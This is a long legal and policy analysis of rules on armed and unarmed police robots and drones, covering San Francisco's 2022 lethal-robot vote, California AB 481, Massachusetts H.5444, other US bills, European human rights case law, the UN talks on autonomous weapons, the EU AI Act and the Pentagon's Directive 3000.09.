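A city council can write limits into a robot contract only if the police bring it the contract. There is little American law on police robots. In Governing's *The Rising Call for Regulating Police Robots*, Max Isaacs of the Policing Project says that fewer than half of the states have policies on police drones, and Guariglia of EFF says that most departments have no standards for drones or robots. Existing rules and bills differ on which machines they cover, whether they allow tear gas and Tasers, and what happens to an officer who breaks them.

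### California's approval law

California's AB 481, signed in September 2021, requires police to produce the annual equipment reports and to get approval from their local elected body for that equipment, including unarmed robots and drones. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 257-22* (2022) sets out the law's terms. A department must submit a policy that states the equipment's authorised uses, the legal rules, the training and the means of enforcement. The elected body may approve the policy only if it finds that no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians as safe, and that the policy will protect the public's rights.

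AB 481 doesn't ban any weapon. Its most useful provision for weaponisable robots requires police to get approval before they use even existing equipment "for a purpose, in a manner, or by a person not previously approved", which directly addresses function creep. It also seems to rule out California police improvising as Dallas police did, because no council could hold a vote during a siege.

However, the provision only works if the approved uses are narrow. John Lindsay-Poland monitors the law for the American Friends Service Committee (AFSC), a Quaker group that campaigned against armed robots. *Police can now legally use killer robots* (Har and Lauer, 2022) reports him saying that many approved policies are vague about arming robots and that some departments may presume they have permission. For example, a policy that allows robots in any "critical incident" could be read as covering almost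 any use of one during a siege.

Elected bodies don't always look closely at police proposals either. San Francisco's supervisors used a single sentence to make every finding that AB 481 requires for the department's whole inventory, from bomb robots to bean-bag rounds. In the ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco's Killer Robot Debate*, AFSC says that most California politicians avoid challenging police proposals unless residents organise against them. AFSC helped organise that opposition, so it has a reason to stress its importance, but events in San Francisco largely support its claim.

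### San Francisco, autumn 2022

David Chiu, who wrote AB 481 as a state legislator, said he never considered killer robots while the bill was going through the legislature. San Francisco's police had owned robots for more than a decade without a specific rule on using them for force, and according to AFSC, their earliest draft policy under AB 481 did not describe how officers could use the robots.

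Supervisor Aaron Peskin proposed filling the gap with a line barring police from using robots to apply force against any person. The police department objected. It said it would not fit firearms to its robots but wanted to be able to attach explosives to breach a barricade or disorient a suspect.

A later draft replaced Peskin's line with permission to kill when an imminent risk to the life of the public or officers "outweighs any other force option available", according to Axios' *New ordinance lets police robots use lethal force* (2022). This was a poor test because it is unclear what it means for a risk to outweigh a force option.

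On 29 November 2022 the supervisors amended the clause and passed the policy by 8 votes to 3. The amended clause required an imminent risk to life. It also required officers to have tried other force or de-escalation without success, or to have concluded after "evaluating" these options that they would fail, so a commander did not have to try tear gas before using a bomb. In the ordinance's version, the clause covered risk to members of the public and no longer mentioned officers. If the supervisors omitted officers deliberately, the change fits the argument that police who are out of danger can't claim self-defence, although it would also have excluded a threat to officers on the cordon.

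Har and Lauer reported that "a limited number of high-ranking officers" could authorise deadly force. The ordinance names three, any of whom could have approved it alone: the chief, the assistant chief of operations and the deputy chief of special operations. AFSC calls this a perfunctory check and complains that police policies settle who may use a weapon instead of whether anyone should. That is a little unfair, because the November clause did set conditions, but the same three officials would have judged whether an incident met them.

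In *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), the department said that a robot could carry an explosive charge to breach a building with a violent or armed person inside, and that the charge would "incapacitate or disorient" that person. Although the supervisors had approved the use of lethal force with robots, a police spokesperson told Mission Local (2022) that there was no "specific plan in place" for it, because such operations would be rare.

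After a week of protests, five of the eight supervisors who had voted for the policy changed sides. On 6 December the board voted 8–3 to replace the clause with the sentence "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option." On 13 December the board voted 10–1 to give the whole policy final approval. The sentence is still in the San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy*, which took effect on 22 January 2023.

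The board reversed itself, as news reports said, but it did not return to Peskin's proposed ban on all robot force against people. The final rule bars only deadly force. The policy lets officers use robots in arrests, critical incidents and searches under warrant, and its section on robots does not forbid releasing tear gas from one.

It is also unclear whether the ban covers explosive breaching charges. The department's statement classed these charges as intermediate force, or higher if they killed or seriously injured someone. A commander could therefore argue that a charge meant to knock down a wall was not a "deadly force option" when she approved it. The better reading is that the supervisors banned such charges, because the department had asked for them under the deadly-force clause. But the policy isn't explicit, and the collapsed roof in Maine shows that an attack on a building can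 easily harm the person inside.

The department's robot-mounted disruptors raise a similar problem. They are meant to open suspicious packages, but the only authorised uses for that category of equipment are warrants at fortified locations, barricaded suspects, active shooters and hostage rescues. This is probably careless drafting, since the category also includes tools for breaking down doors. Read literally, the list of uses lets officers take a robot with a disruptor to a barricaded person, provided they don't use it to kill that person.

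### Oakland and the governor's veto

The dispute in Oakland was about a robot's shotgun attachment, which police acknowledged they could load with live rounds in an emergency. According to Mission Local, in October 2022 they removed the language that would have let them kill with robots, but said they hoped to pursue the option in the future. Har and Lauer add that Oakland still planned to equip its robots with pepper spray. Both cities therefore gave up killing by robot, at least for the time being, but did not give up less-lethal force.

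Both chambers of the state legislature then unanimously passed AB 2681, a bill against weaponised robots that would have applied to every police department. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 22 September 2024, according to Mondaq. He thought it too restrictive and argued that police must "sometimes use remotely operated robots to deploy less-lethal force" (quoted in Governing).

Newsom's objection was about tear gas and similar weapons, and it does not support putting guns or bombs on robots. A bill that banned only lethal weapons would have met his objection, but it would also have allowed police to use gas as they did in Lubbock. Because of the veto, each city and county in California still decides for itself under AB 481.

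### Massachusetts: H.5444

The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.5444* is the most detailed American text on the subject. Its three main prohibitions apply to private citizens as well as police. Nobody may knowingly make, modify, sell, possess or operate a robot fitted with a weapon. Nobody may use a robot, armed or not, to threaten a crime or criminally harass someone. Nobody may use one to physically restrain, or try to restrain, a person.

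The bill defines a robotic device as one that moves or flies at a distance from its operator in response to commands, sensor data or both. This covers drones and ground robots, whether remote-controlled or autonomous. Weapons include firearms, explosives, chemical irritants such as tear gas, and projectiles such as rubber bullets. The ban on using robots to restrain people applies even if the robot is unarmed. The Lubbock operator would have committed a crime under the bill if he had driven his robot onto a man in Massachusetts to hold him down.

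Police may have an armed robot, or one with a disruptor, to dispose of explosives, or to destroy property when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury. A third exception, for testing and training, contains a drafting error. It refers to "the uses permitted by clauses (ii) and (iii)", which are the destruction of property and the training exception itself. Read literally, it lets police train to destroy property but not to dispose of explosives. The drafters presumably meant clauses (i) and (ii).

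The property exception matters more, because it does not require the building to be empty. It would not have protected the Dallas officers, because their chief said openly that the aim was to stop the gunman. But officers in Massachusetts who set off a charge against a wall with a gunman behind it could say they were trying to destroy the wall. A court might not believe them, but a clause forbidding explosives near a person would leave much less room for that argument.

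The bill also exempts the US Department of Defense, the National Guard and defence contractors, and lets the state attorney general grant waivers for education, entertainment and research into preventing weaponisation. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) isn't listed as exempt, but that may make little practical difference because states have limited power over federal officers carrying out federal duties.

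The bill requires a warrant only for robots with a weapon or a disruptor, and only where an officer would need a warrant anyway. It adds no warrant requirement for the unarmed camera drones that do nearly all the surveillance, although the Daily Hampshire Gazette reported that the House had voted to restrict police surveillance by drone. An earlier version required a warrant whenever a police robot entered private property, except in an emergency, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts.

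Lawmakers have filed similar bills in every session since 2017. This bill passed the House in June 2026 by 155 votes to 1, with support from Boston Dynamics and the drone industry's trade association. On 16 July it was still with the Senate Committee on Ways and Means, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology*. The formal session was due to end on 31 July.

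The Massachusetts bill probably did not become law. At the end of November, Guariglia wrote that Americans were realising they had no laws to protect them from armed police robots, which would be an odd claim if Massachusetts had just passed one. This isn't proof, because he overlooked an older law in North Dakota. The Senate could also have put the bill's text into a larger package, such as the state's economic development bill, which Mondaq described as possible.

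### Approval, reporting and enforcement

The strength of a ban depends on how well violations can be detected and acted on. California's law, San Francisco's policy and the Massachusetts bill approach this very differently.

| | AB 481 | San Francisco policy | H.5444 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves force in an incident | Left to local policy | Nobody may approve deadly force; no special approver for other force by robot | No official named; a state secretary would write detailed rules |
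| What police report | Yearly: uses, complaints, audits, violations, costs and numbers | The same, plus outcomes and injuries | Quarterly, for robots with a weapon or disruptor: time, target, purpose, legal ground and any warrant |
| Who enforces the rule | The local elected body, at its yearly review | Police commanders, the chief, the Police Commission and a civilian watchdog | Prosecutors, and individuals who sue |
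| Penalty | The body withdraws approval or changes the policy | Discipline, including suspension | At least 18 months in custody for an armed robot; damages |

San Francisco's police department investigates breaches itself, and the chief decides the penalty, up to a ten-day suspension. This is a weakness because the chief is also one of the few people who might order a robot to kill. If the chief's own order were the breach, discipline would depend on the civilian watchdog and the Police Commission. Under the ordinance, the city also takes on no duty for which it would owe damages, so an injured person would have to sue under some other law.

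H.5444 is much tougher. It lets any individual sue over a violation and recover legal fees, so enforcement doesn't depend on a prosecutor who works with the police every day. It is less clear whether prosecutors would use the criminal penalties against an officer. A jury might be reluctant to convict someone who had stopped a massacre, especially if she faced a mandatory 18 months in custody.

The bill doesn't require its reports to include who approved the use of the robot or whether the robot hurt anyone. The reports also cover only robots with a weapon or a disruptor, so they would omit incidents in which an unarmed robot pinned somebody, even though the bill makes that a crime.

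Annual reports under AB 481 are useful only if police submit them and politicians read them. In May 2024 Supervisor Dean Preston announced that San Francisco's police had failed to update the board on their equipment, in apparent violation of the law, according to 48 Hills' *SF cops haven't disclosed the latest in military gear* (2024). The department's policy also weakens the law's remedy. According to the ordinance, AB 481 obliges supervisors to withdraw approval or require changes if they find that equipment has not complied with the law, but the policy says only that they "may" do so.

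### New York, North Dakota and Congress

A New York City bill proposed by Councilmember Jennifer Gutierrez in 2026 would bar the city's police department from using or threatening to use a robot armed with any weapon, or using a robot in any way likely to cause physical injury, according to CBS News. The second ban would cover pinning or ramming someone, which many other texts omit. Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) recommended a very similar city bill as a model for the world, but the council evidently did not adopt that earlier bill.

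The 2026 bill does not apply to drones, so departmental policy would still decide whether they can be armed. This is a large omission, since New York's police regularly fly drones over reported shootings, robberies and crowds, and Axon and Mithril Defense chose to arm drones. The bill would keep weapons off robot dogs, which attract the most public anger but are less common than drones.

At state level, Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* describes a bill much like the one in Massachusetts, with exceptions for bomb disposal and for destroying property in an emergency. Violators would face penalties of $25,000 to $100,000. Governing mentions another New York bill that would also ban unarmed police robots that "may potentially cause injury". That wording is too broad to work well, because any robot heavy enough to carry a bomb could injure someone. Popular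 Science also reports that a Montana bill would have stopped anyone, including police, from arming a robot, and that a Rhode Island bill would have kept police from acquiring robot dogs or drones at all. None of the bills Popular Science surveyed had passed.

A 2015 North Dakota law shows how a proposed ban can end up permitting some of what it was meant to prohibit. The original bill would have required a warrant for drone surveillance and banned all weapons on police drones. According to the ACLU of Massachusetts' *New North Dakota law allows police to weaponize drones*, a lobbyist friendly to police and the drone industry got the wording changed at the last minute so that the ban no longer covered less-lethal weapons. Police could then arm drones with Tasers and tear gas. A cautious police lawyer might previously have advised against a Taser drone because nobody had approved one, but the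 law gave departments a statute to cite.

The American Security Robotics Act, a federal bill, would stop federal agencies from buying or operating ground robots made by companies from China and other designated adversaries, and would bar federal money for them, according to Newsmax (2026). Its sponsors fear that the robots could send data to China or take orders from there. Fox News' *US targets Chinese robots over security fears* reports that the ban on operating them would begin a year after enactment and would not apply to consumers or private companies. The bill would not stop an agency from buying an American robot and arming it. It might even exclude a supplier that has promised not to arm its robots, since the Chinese company Unitree signed the 2022 pledge.

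### The case for an emergency exception

Police who want an exception to a ban on deadly robot force don't expect to use it often. San Francisco's chief, William Scott, called such force a last resort for a time when "unthinkable mass violence is becoming more commonplace". An exception does little harm in a year without a massacre, but a ban could lead to deaths if a gunman is shooting into a crowd and only a robot can reach him.

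AB 481 makes this argument more pressing because it requires police to seek authorisation in advance. Ruben Lopez, a SWAT lieutenant in Los Angeles, said of armed robots that "we'll cross that bridge when we come to it", but confirmed that his department would need authorisation to deploy one. If an emergency arises before the department has authorisation, it will have to break the law or do without the robot.

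Some doubts about arming robots come from within policing. Mark Lomax, a former head of the National Tactical Officers Association, told Har and Lauer that police often have better options than a robot when they need lethal force, because bombs damage buildings and endanger other people. He thought the risk too great for many departments in populated cities. Robots can also mishandle explosives. In 2011 a San Francisco police robot dropped some old grenades and ran over them, although none went off.

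Whether a ban on armed police robots should include an emergency exception depends largely on whether police would obey a total ban. If commanders would break it in a real emergency anyway, an exception with conditions and training is safer than another plan invented in 20 minutes. If they would obey it, an exception is more dangerous, because it gives the department a reason to buy mounts, train operators and look for situations that qualify. San Francisco's clause was a poor compromise because it permitted armed use when the department had no plan to make that use safer.

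A better exception would settle these points beforehand. It could require that the suspect can kill someone outside the police cordon at that moment, that no bystander is within range of the weapon, and that the team has a way to deal with a charge that fails to explode. Police would also have to report each use to an outside body within days. Few sieges would meet these conditions, but a department that wants the power only for massacres should not object to that.

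### What police could still do

Applying the rules to particular acts makes the gaps easier to see. In the table, we assume that H.5444 and the New York City bill became law as written.

| What police do | San Francisco policy | H.5444 | New York City bill | North Dakota law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill a suspect with a bomb on a ground robot | Forbidden | A crime, unless it counts as destroying property | Forbidden | Not covered |
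| Release tear gas from a ground robot | Not expressly forbidden | A crime | Forbidden | Not covered |
| Hold someone down with an unarmed ground robot | Not expressly forbidden unless deadly | A crime | Forbidden if likely to injure | Not covered |
| Fire a Taser from a drone | Separate drone policy applies | A crime | Not covered | Allowed |

H.5444 has the fewest gaps, but it does not cover ramming a suspect with an unarmed drone, which involves neither a weapon nor restraint. Ordinary assault law would have to deal with that. The simplest fix would be for lawmakers to adopt New York City's wording on injury and extend it to drones.

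That is close to what EFF asked for in June 2026, when it said cities should not buy weaponised drones or robots and should restrict multi-purpose ones from causing harm. A ban on buying armed robots would stop police from buying a Taser drone, but not from using a robot to deliver a bomb as Dallas police did, because Dallas bought its robot unarmed. The restriction on harm would cover that use. It would still let police use a robot as Los Angeles County did in 2016, when a robot's claw took a gun from an armed suspect without hurting him.

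The Policing Project's model rules, *Police Robots*, cover both drones and ground robots. Under the *Accountability* section, regulation should specify how police may use robots instead of leaving the choice to individual officers. The framework would also place a moratorium on force and allow physical contact only in limited circumstances, such as a rescue. Isaacs told Governing that arming a robot might sometimes be appropriate, but that "the evidence isn't there" yet.

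The moratorium addresses Newsom's objection better than a permanent ban does, because lawmakers could lift it for tear gas if research showed that delivering gas by robot prevented shootings. But American police would produce no new cases to study during a moratorium, so legislators would have to rely on simulations, past incidents like Lubbock and places without a moratorium. They would also need to set an end date or appoint the task force that the Policing Project suggests, or the moratorium would become a permanent ban by default.

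The framework also requires a human to oversee a robot's interactions with people and be accountable for them, even if the robot moves by itself. H.5444 has no such requirement. It treats remote-controlled and autonomous machines alike, which strengthens its ban but also extends its exceptions to autonomous machines. Nothing in the text would stop police from letting software decide when to set off a charge against a door. Neither H.5444 nor San Francisco's policy specifies what an operator must be able to see before using force or what an armed robot should do if it loses contact. San Francisco requires robot operators to complete a six-week FBI course on hazardous devices, which is sensible preparation for handling bombs but not for deciding whether to use force on a person.

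San Francisco's ban is also in the part of its policy on ground robots. The city's drones, which far outnumber its dozen working ground robots, come under a separate ordinance. In September 2026, Lipton and Hussain wrote in *EFF to San Francisco Police* (2026) that the department had expanded its drone use faster than its written policy and had evaded local and state oversight. By then the police had proposed a new drone policy. The supervisors, who had debated the ground robots for weeks, could use that policy to specify whether officers may arm drones.

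## What falls between the rules for war and the rules for policing

City councils and state legislatures make rules for the police forces under them. Units that guard borders and fight terrorism usually answer to a national government instead, and many train with soldiers and buy similar equipment. The rules on military robots still mostly don't cover these units, because some apply only in armed conflict, some only to weapons that pick their own targets, and some only to the Pentagon. None of these rules applies when police send a remote-controlled robot to kill a terrorist in a block of flats.

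Human rights law covers any use of force by a state, including force used through a robot. But its detailed rules on police weapons are mostly about officers with guns, so commanders have to work out for themselves what those rules mean for robots.

### Judging the plan as well as the shots

The UN's Basic Principles on force and firearms apply to anyone who exercises police powers, including soldiers doing police work. A government can't use a public emergency, such as one declared after a terrorist attack, to justify departing from them. Under the Principles, governments should give police a range of equipment, such as shields, armoured vehicles and less-lethal weapons, so that officers need to shoot less often. An unarmed robot fits that instruction well. A robot with a Taser may fit it too, but under the Principles less-lethal weapons should be carefully evaluated to limit the danger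 to bystanders.

The strictest sentence in the Principles limits intentional killing with firearms. A bomb on a robot isn't a firearm, and neither are the tracks of a robot that pins someone down. Police still can't escape the limit by choosing a more destructive weapon, because the right to life covers killing by any means. The practical rules are harder to apply. For example, the Principles require police to regulate how they store and issue firearms, but a bomb squad may have ordinary reasons, unrelated to using force, for storing both its explosives and its robot.

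Some of the rules become stricter when a robot is involved. Officers must identify themselves and warn a suspect before they fire, unless a warning would put them at undue risk, endanger someone else or be pointless. An operator in a van outside can rarely claim that a warning would put her at risk, and she can probably give one through a loudspeaker on the robot. Police must also get medical help to an injured person as soon as possible. A robot can't give first aid, so the commander needs a plan for getting medics past the danger that led her to send it.

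The European Court of Human Rights considered planning of this kind in *McCann and Others v United Kingdom* (1995). In Gibraltar on 6 March 1988, soldiers from the SAS, a British special-forces regiment, shot dead three members of the IRA, an Irish republican armed group. The authorities believed the three had parked a car bomb and could set it off with a button in a pocket. None of them had a gun or a detonator, and the car contained no bomb, although police later found explosives in a second car, in Spain.

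The court did not blame the soldiers, who honestly and with good reason believed what their superiors had told them. But it found, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life, because officials had planned and controlled the operation badly. The officials had let the suspects enter Gibraltar when they could have stopped them at the border. They had also allowed too little for the chance that their intelligence was wrong, and had then sent in soldiers trained to keep shooting until a suspect was dead.

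Suppose police believe a man in a flat is wearing an explosive vest, and they send in a robot carrying a bomb. The operator detonates the bomb, but the man had no vest. On the reasoning in *McCann*, her honest belief that he was wearing one would not be enough. A court would also ask how sure the intelligence officers were, whether anyone told her about their doubts, and whether police could have arrested the man in the street that morning.

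It should also ask why the robot carried only a bomb. Like the soldiers in Gibraltar, who had learned one response, a robot with a single lethal payload can respond in only one way. Someone chose that payload before the robot reached the door, perhaps before anyone knew whether killing would be necessary. If the robot had also carried a loudspeaker and tear gas, the commander could have put off deciding whether to kill.

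The approach in *McCann* suits robot operations because several people share the work. A court following it can hold the state responsible for a bad plan even if it finds that no individual committed a crime, whereas the grand jury in Dallas had to decide whether officers had committed one.

The nine dissenting judges in *McCann* warned against hindsight. They thought that arresting the suspects at the border might have meant releasing them for lack of evidence, leaving them free to try again. A similar objection would arise in a robot case, because a commander who waits for better information may give a bomber time to act. The court decided *McCann* by ten votes to nine, so the case doesn't show how strictly it would judge a hurried decision involving a robot.

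The court has kept its focus on planning in later cases, however. In *Finogenov and Others v Russia* (2011), it accepted that Russian forces could pump a narcotic gas into a Moscow theatre where gunmen held more than 900 hostages, but found a violation because officials had prepared poorly to treat the hostages, more than a hundred of whom died. In *Tagayeva and Others v Russia* (2017), about the school siege in Beslan, it criticised Russia for anti-terrorism laws that set too few limits on force. A European state that armed its robots without writing rules for their use might therefore be in breach partly for that reason.

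None of these judgments binds the United States. It has ratified the main UN treaty that protects the right to life, but American courts do not apply that treaty directly. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the US Supreme Court told judges to consider the events leading up to a police shooting as well as the moment of danger. It left open whether police should be held responsible for creating the danger by their own mistakes, the question that decided *McCann*.

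### The convention on conventional weapons

The international talks on "killer robots" take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty applies to armed conflict. A 2001 amendment extended it to civil wars for the states that accept the amendment, but expressly excluded riots and "isolated and sporadic acts of violence".

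Calling an attack terrorism doesn't make it an armed conflict. For fighting inside a country to count as one, it has to be fairly intense and the armed group has to be organised. A gunman in a basement meets neither condition. Even in Haiti, the UN human rights office has applied the policing standard to the security forces, including their use of drones.

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft by the convention's group of government experts, covers only weapons that find, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human operator". This leaves out the Dallas robot and any Taser drone with a pilot, because a remote operator chooses the target. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where.

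The draft is less narrow about injury. It does not exclude a weapon merely because it can be used without killing, so in a war it could cover an autonomous machine that wounds people. Several of its safeguards would also be useful in policing. States should limit how long and over what area a weapon operates, make sure that people can deactivate it in time, and guard against automation bias. But the draft never mentions law enforcement, and its instruction to restrict these weapons to military objects would make no sense for police.

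The December 2025 draft included a phrase that might have connected the text to policing. It required human judgement and control to ensure compliance with "international law, in particular IHL" (international humanitarian law, the law of war). During the final talks, Human Rights Watch (2026) welcomed similar wording because it also covered human rights law. The experts adopted their report overnight on 4–5 September 2026 without this wording. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), states including Russia and the United States had insisted on changes, and the final version refers only to the law of war. It also omits the draft's references to predictability and reliability.

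The deletion doesn't free police from human rights law, which applies whether or not a weapons text mentions it. But the report is the closest thing to an international agreement on what human control of a weapon involves, and states have now tied it to war. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained that states had diluted the text in the last hours, so the final definition is unlikely to have been extended to remote-controlled weapons either.

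### What the states agreed in November

The convention's members met for a week in November to decide what to do with the report. Their decisions need consensus, so any state effectively has a veto, as the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* notes. According to Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder*, delegates bargain late into the last night, and clauses they have discussed for years disappear because someone still objects.

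Early on 21 November 2026 the states agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. They have not agreed to make it binding, and A News reports that the experts will also recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible.

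Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a treaty on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). If all 98 belong to the convention, they make up about three-quarters of its 128 parties. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed negotiations, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press.

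Those who oppose a treaty mainly argue that existing law is enough. Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own forms of human control, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Russia also said autonomous weapons had large advantages. The American delegation wanted more work on how the law of war already applies, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. India did not want rules that stigmatise new technology or hold back legitimate research.

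Supporters reply that the law of war places duties on states and people, not machines, so it may be unclear who is responsible for a machine's mistake. Austria told the same meeting that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not settle the open questions. Neither side's argument was about policing. Even if the law of war is enough for soldiers, it doesn't help someone in a police siege, because it doesn't apply there.

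The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and helps victims of war, is one of the few participants to connect the talks on autonomous weapons with policing. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) warns that if states develop autonomous weapons for use against people, police and other security forces may end up using them too. The ICRC argues that such use would probably violate the human rights limits on police force. It proposed banning any autonomous weapon that is triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people.

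Such a ban could help even if it bound only armies. The protocol on blinding lasers forbids states to transfer them to anyone, so police have no obvious way to buy one. But a ban in war doesn't always extend to policing. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids tear gas as a method of warfare but allows it for law enforcement. States could treat a robot with a Taser as another policing tool, especially since the ICRC's proposal would not cover one that a person controls.

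A future protocol could cover policing, because the 2001 amendment allows new protocols to set their own scope, but the same states would have to agree to that by consensus. They could instead negotiate in the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. In October, 163 states backed a resolution there calling for an instrument. A treaty from the Assembly would not inherit the convention's limit to armed conflict, but the countries that make most of the weapons might not join. South Africa, which wants binding rules, warned at the September meeting against moving the talks elsewhere.

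One statement from a UN body does cover peacetime. In *General Comment 36* (2018), the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main civil rights treaty, said that states should not put autonomous weapons into operation in war or peace unless their use conforms with the right to life. It also said that less-lethal weapons should be independently tested. These are authoritative interpretations of a binding treaty, but the committee can't order a police force to give up a robot.

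### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's *AI Act* (2024) regulates software by its purpose. It does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whichever organisation uses them. But according to the Act's preamble, a military system comes under the Act if someone later uses it for law enforcement or public security, even temporarily.

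Counter-terrorism can count as either national security or law enforcement. The Act's definition of law enforcement includes protecting the public from threats, so the Act should cover a police team that uses a robot to arrest a bomber. An intelligence service that buys the same robot only to protect national security would be exempt. This gives a government some incentive to describe the purchase as national security, although this would be hard to defend if officers then used the robot in ordinary drug raids.

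For police, the Act mostly regulates how software identifies and assesses people. It forbids them to use live facial recognition in public places, except to find certain victims and suspects or to prevent an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack. A court or an independent authority must normally approve each use first. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must ask for it within 24 hours. The ban would not apply to a robot that scans faces during a siege inside a private flat, because the flat is not a public place.

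The Act also lists high-risk uses. Makers of systems for these uses will have to design them so that a person can understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. The list includes detecting people for border control but has no matching entry for ordinary police work. Software that spots people near a border fence may therefore face these rules while similar software that helps a police robot spot a man in a basement does not. If the robot identified the man by his face, it would come under the entry for biometric identification.

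No entry on the list mentions weapons or the use of force. A police robot that used AI to decide when to fire a Taser would be far more dangerous than many of the listed systems, but the Act would cover it only if one of its other functions fell within its scope. A simple remote-controlled robot may contain no AI, in which case the Act does not apply, even if the robot is armed.

### The Pentagon's directive

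American policy on autonomous weapons comes mainly from Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Firlej and Taeihagh explain that the United States avoided the word "control" because it might imply that a weapon needs constant human input. The 2012 version relied heavily on testing before deployment. It also required that a weapon stop or prompt the operator for further input if it can't complete an attack as the operator intended.

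The directive is an internal Pentagon order, so it doesn't bind other departments. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which has bought robot dogs, belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, and the FBI belongs to the Department of Justice. City police don't answer to the federal government. If the Pentagon gives a police force a surplus robot, the robot will keep any stop button it has, but the directive won't require the police to have one.

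The directive would not fit police robots well even if it applied to them. Its most demanding step, a review by senior officials, covers autonomous weapons, not weapons that a person aims and fires. It also excludes unarmed platforms, so a bomb-disposal robot would be outside it until someone fitted a weapon.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would put much of the directive into law. The bill is more specific than the directive, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and end an attack. The weapon would need a fail-safe that allows manual control and would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses.

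The provisions would not ban autonomous weapons, which the committee broadly supports and wants the Pentagon to use more. Testing would rely on an office whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds. Even if Congress enacts every provision, they would apply only to the military.

Still, police have more to learn from this draft than from the Geneva text. An incident database would be particularly useful, since no federal agency counts how often police robots hurt people. Congress could require similar records and fail-safes from federal law-enforcement agencies, and could make them a condition of the grants that pay for local police robots. The wording would need to change, because a rule letting police fire whenever the law of armed conflict allows it would give them far too much freedom.

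### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a border force with a counter-terrorism team buys a tracked robot with a Taser, a rifle mount and software that detects people. An operator normally controls both weapons, but the software could fire them too. The table compares a force in an EU country with a US federal force.

| Step | Force in an EU country | US federal force |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the robot | AI Act for the detection software, nothing in it on the weapons | Purchasing rules and agency policy, not Directive 3000.09 |
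| Checking that the weapons are lawful | General duty to protect life | Agency policy, if it requires a check |
| Looking for people at the border | AI Act's high-risk rules | Constitutional limits on searches |
| Operator shoots a barricaded man | European human rights law, including *McCann* on planning | Constitutional limits on force |
| Software decides when to shoot him | The same, but not the weapons convention | The same, but not the weapons convention |
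| The violence becomes an armed conflict | Law of war as well as human rights law | Law of war as well as domestic law |
| Investigating a death | European human rights law requires an effective investigation | Prosecutors and the agency decide how far to go |

If the European force could show that it bought the robot exclusively for national security, the AI Act would not apply, but the right to life still would. A new instrument on autonomous weapons would apply only in an armed conflict, and only if the robot was choosing its own targets. It would bind the force's government only if states made it binding and that government joined.

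The second row shows one of the clearest differences between an army and a police force. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined to review whether a new weapon would be lawful before they adopt it for war. The United States hasn't joined but reviews its military weapons anyway. Police have no equivalent treaty duty to review a particular weapon, and a border force could put this robot into service before any lawyer had considered what it might do in a crowded waiting area.

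Borders add another problem because a robot's operator might be in one country and the person she shoots in another. In *Hernández v. Mesa* (2020), the US Supreme Court refused to let the parents of a Mexican teenager sue for damages after an American border agent fatally shot him from across the border. The agent used a pistol, but parents whose child was killed by a robot would probably face the same obstacle.

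Many of the same legal gaps exist for ordinary police weapons. No treaty governs the design of police shotguns, but general law on the use of force still limits when officers may fire them. That law can deal with robots too, but mostly after somebody has been hurt, through remedies such as damages. The delay matters more for a robot because engineers and buyers have already decided what the operator can see and what happens when the radio fails, and damages can't correct a poor camera view that contributed to a death.

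## How operator controls and overrides are built and tested

An operator driving a robot through a house by radio sees the room only through slightly delayed camera images. When she reacts to an image, her command takes time to reach the robot, and the robot takes more time to carry it out. She then sees the result in the next image and reacts again. Engineers call this cycle a control loop, and a fault anywhere in it can leave her with less control than she thinks she has.

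### The control loop

| Part of the loop | What can fail | What the operator would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Darkness, smoke, a covered lens, a narrow view | A poor picture, but not what lies outside it |
| Video link and screen | Delay, lost detail, a frozen picture | Perhaps nothing, if the room was still anyway |
| Operator | She misjudges what a man is holding, or loses track of which way the robot faces | Usually nothing until something unexpected happens |
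| Command link | Delay, interference, walls that block the signal | The robot responds late or not at all |
| Robot's computer | Software errors, wrong sensor readings | The robot stops or turns for no visible reason |
| Motors, wiring and weapon mount | A loose connection, overheating, a jam | Movement without a command, or no movement after one |

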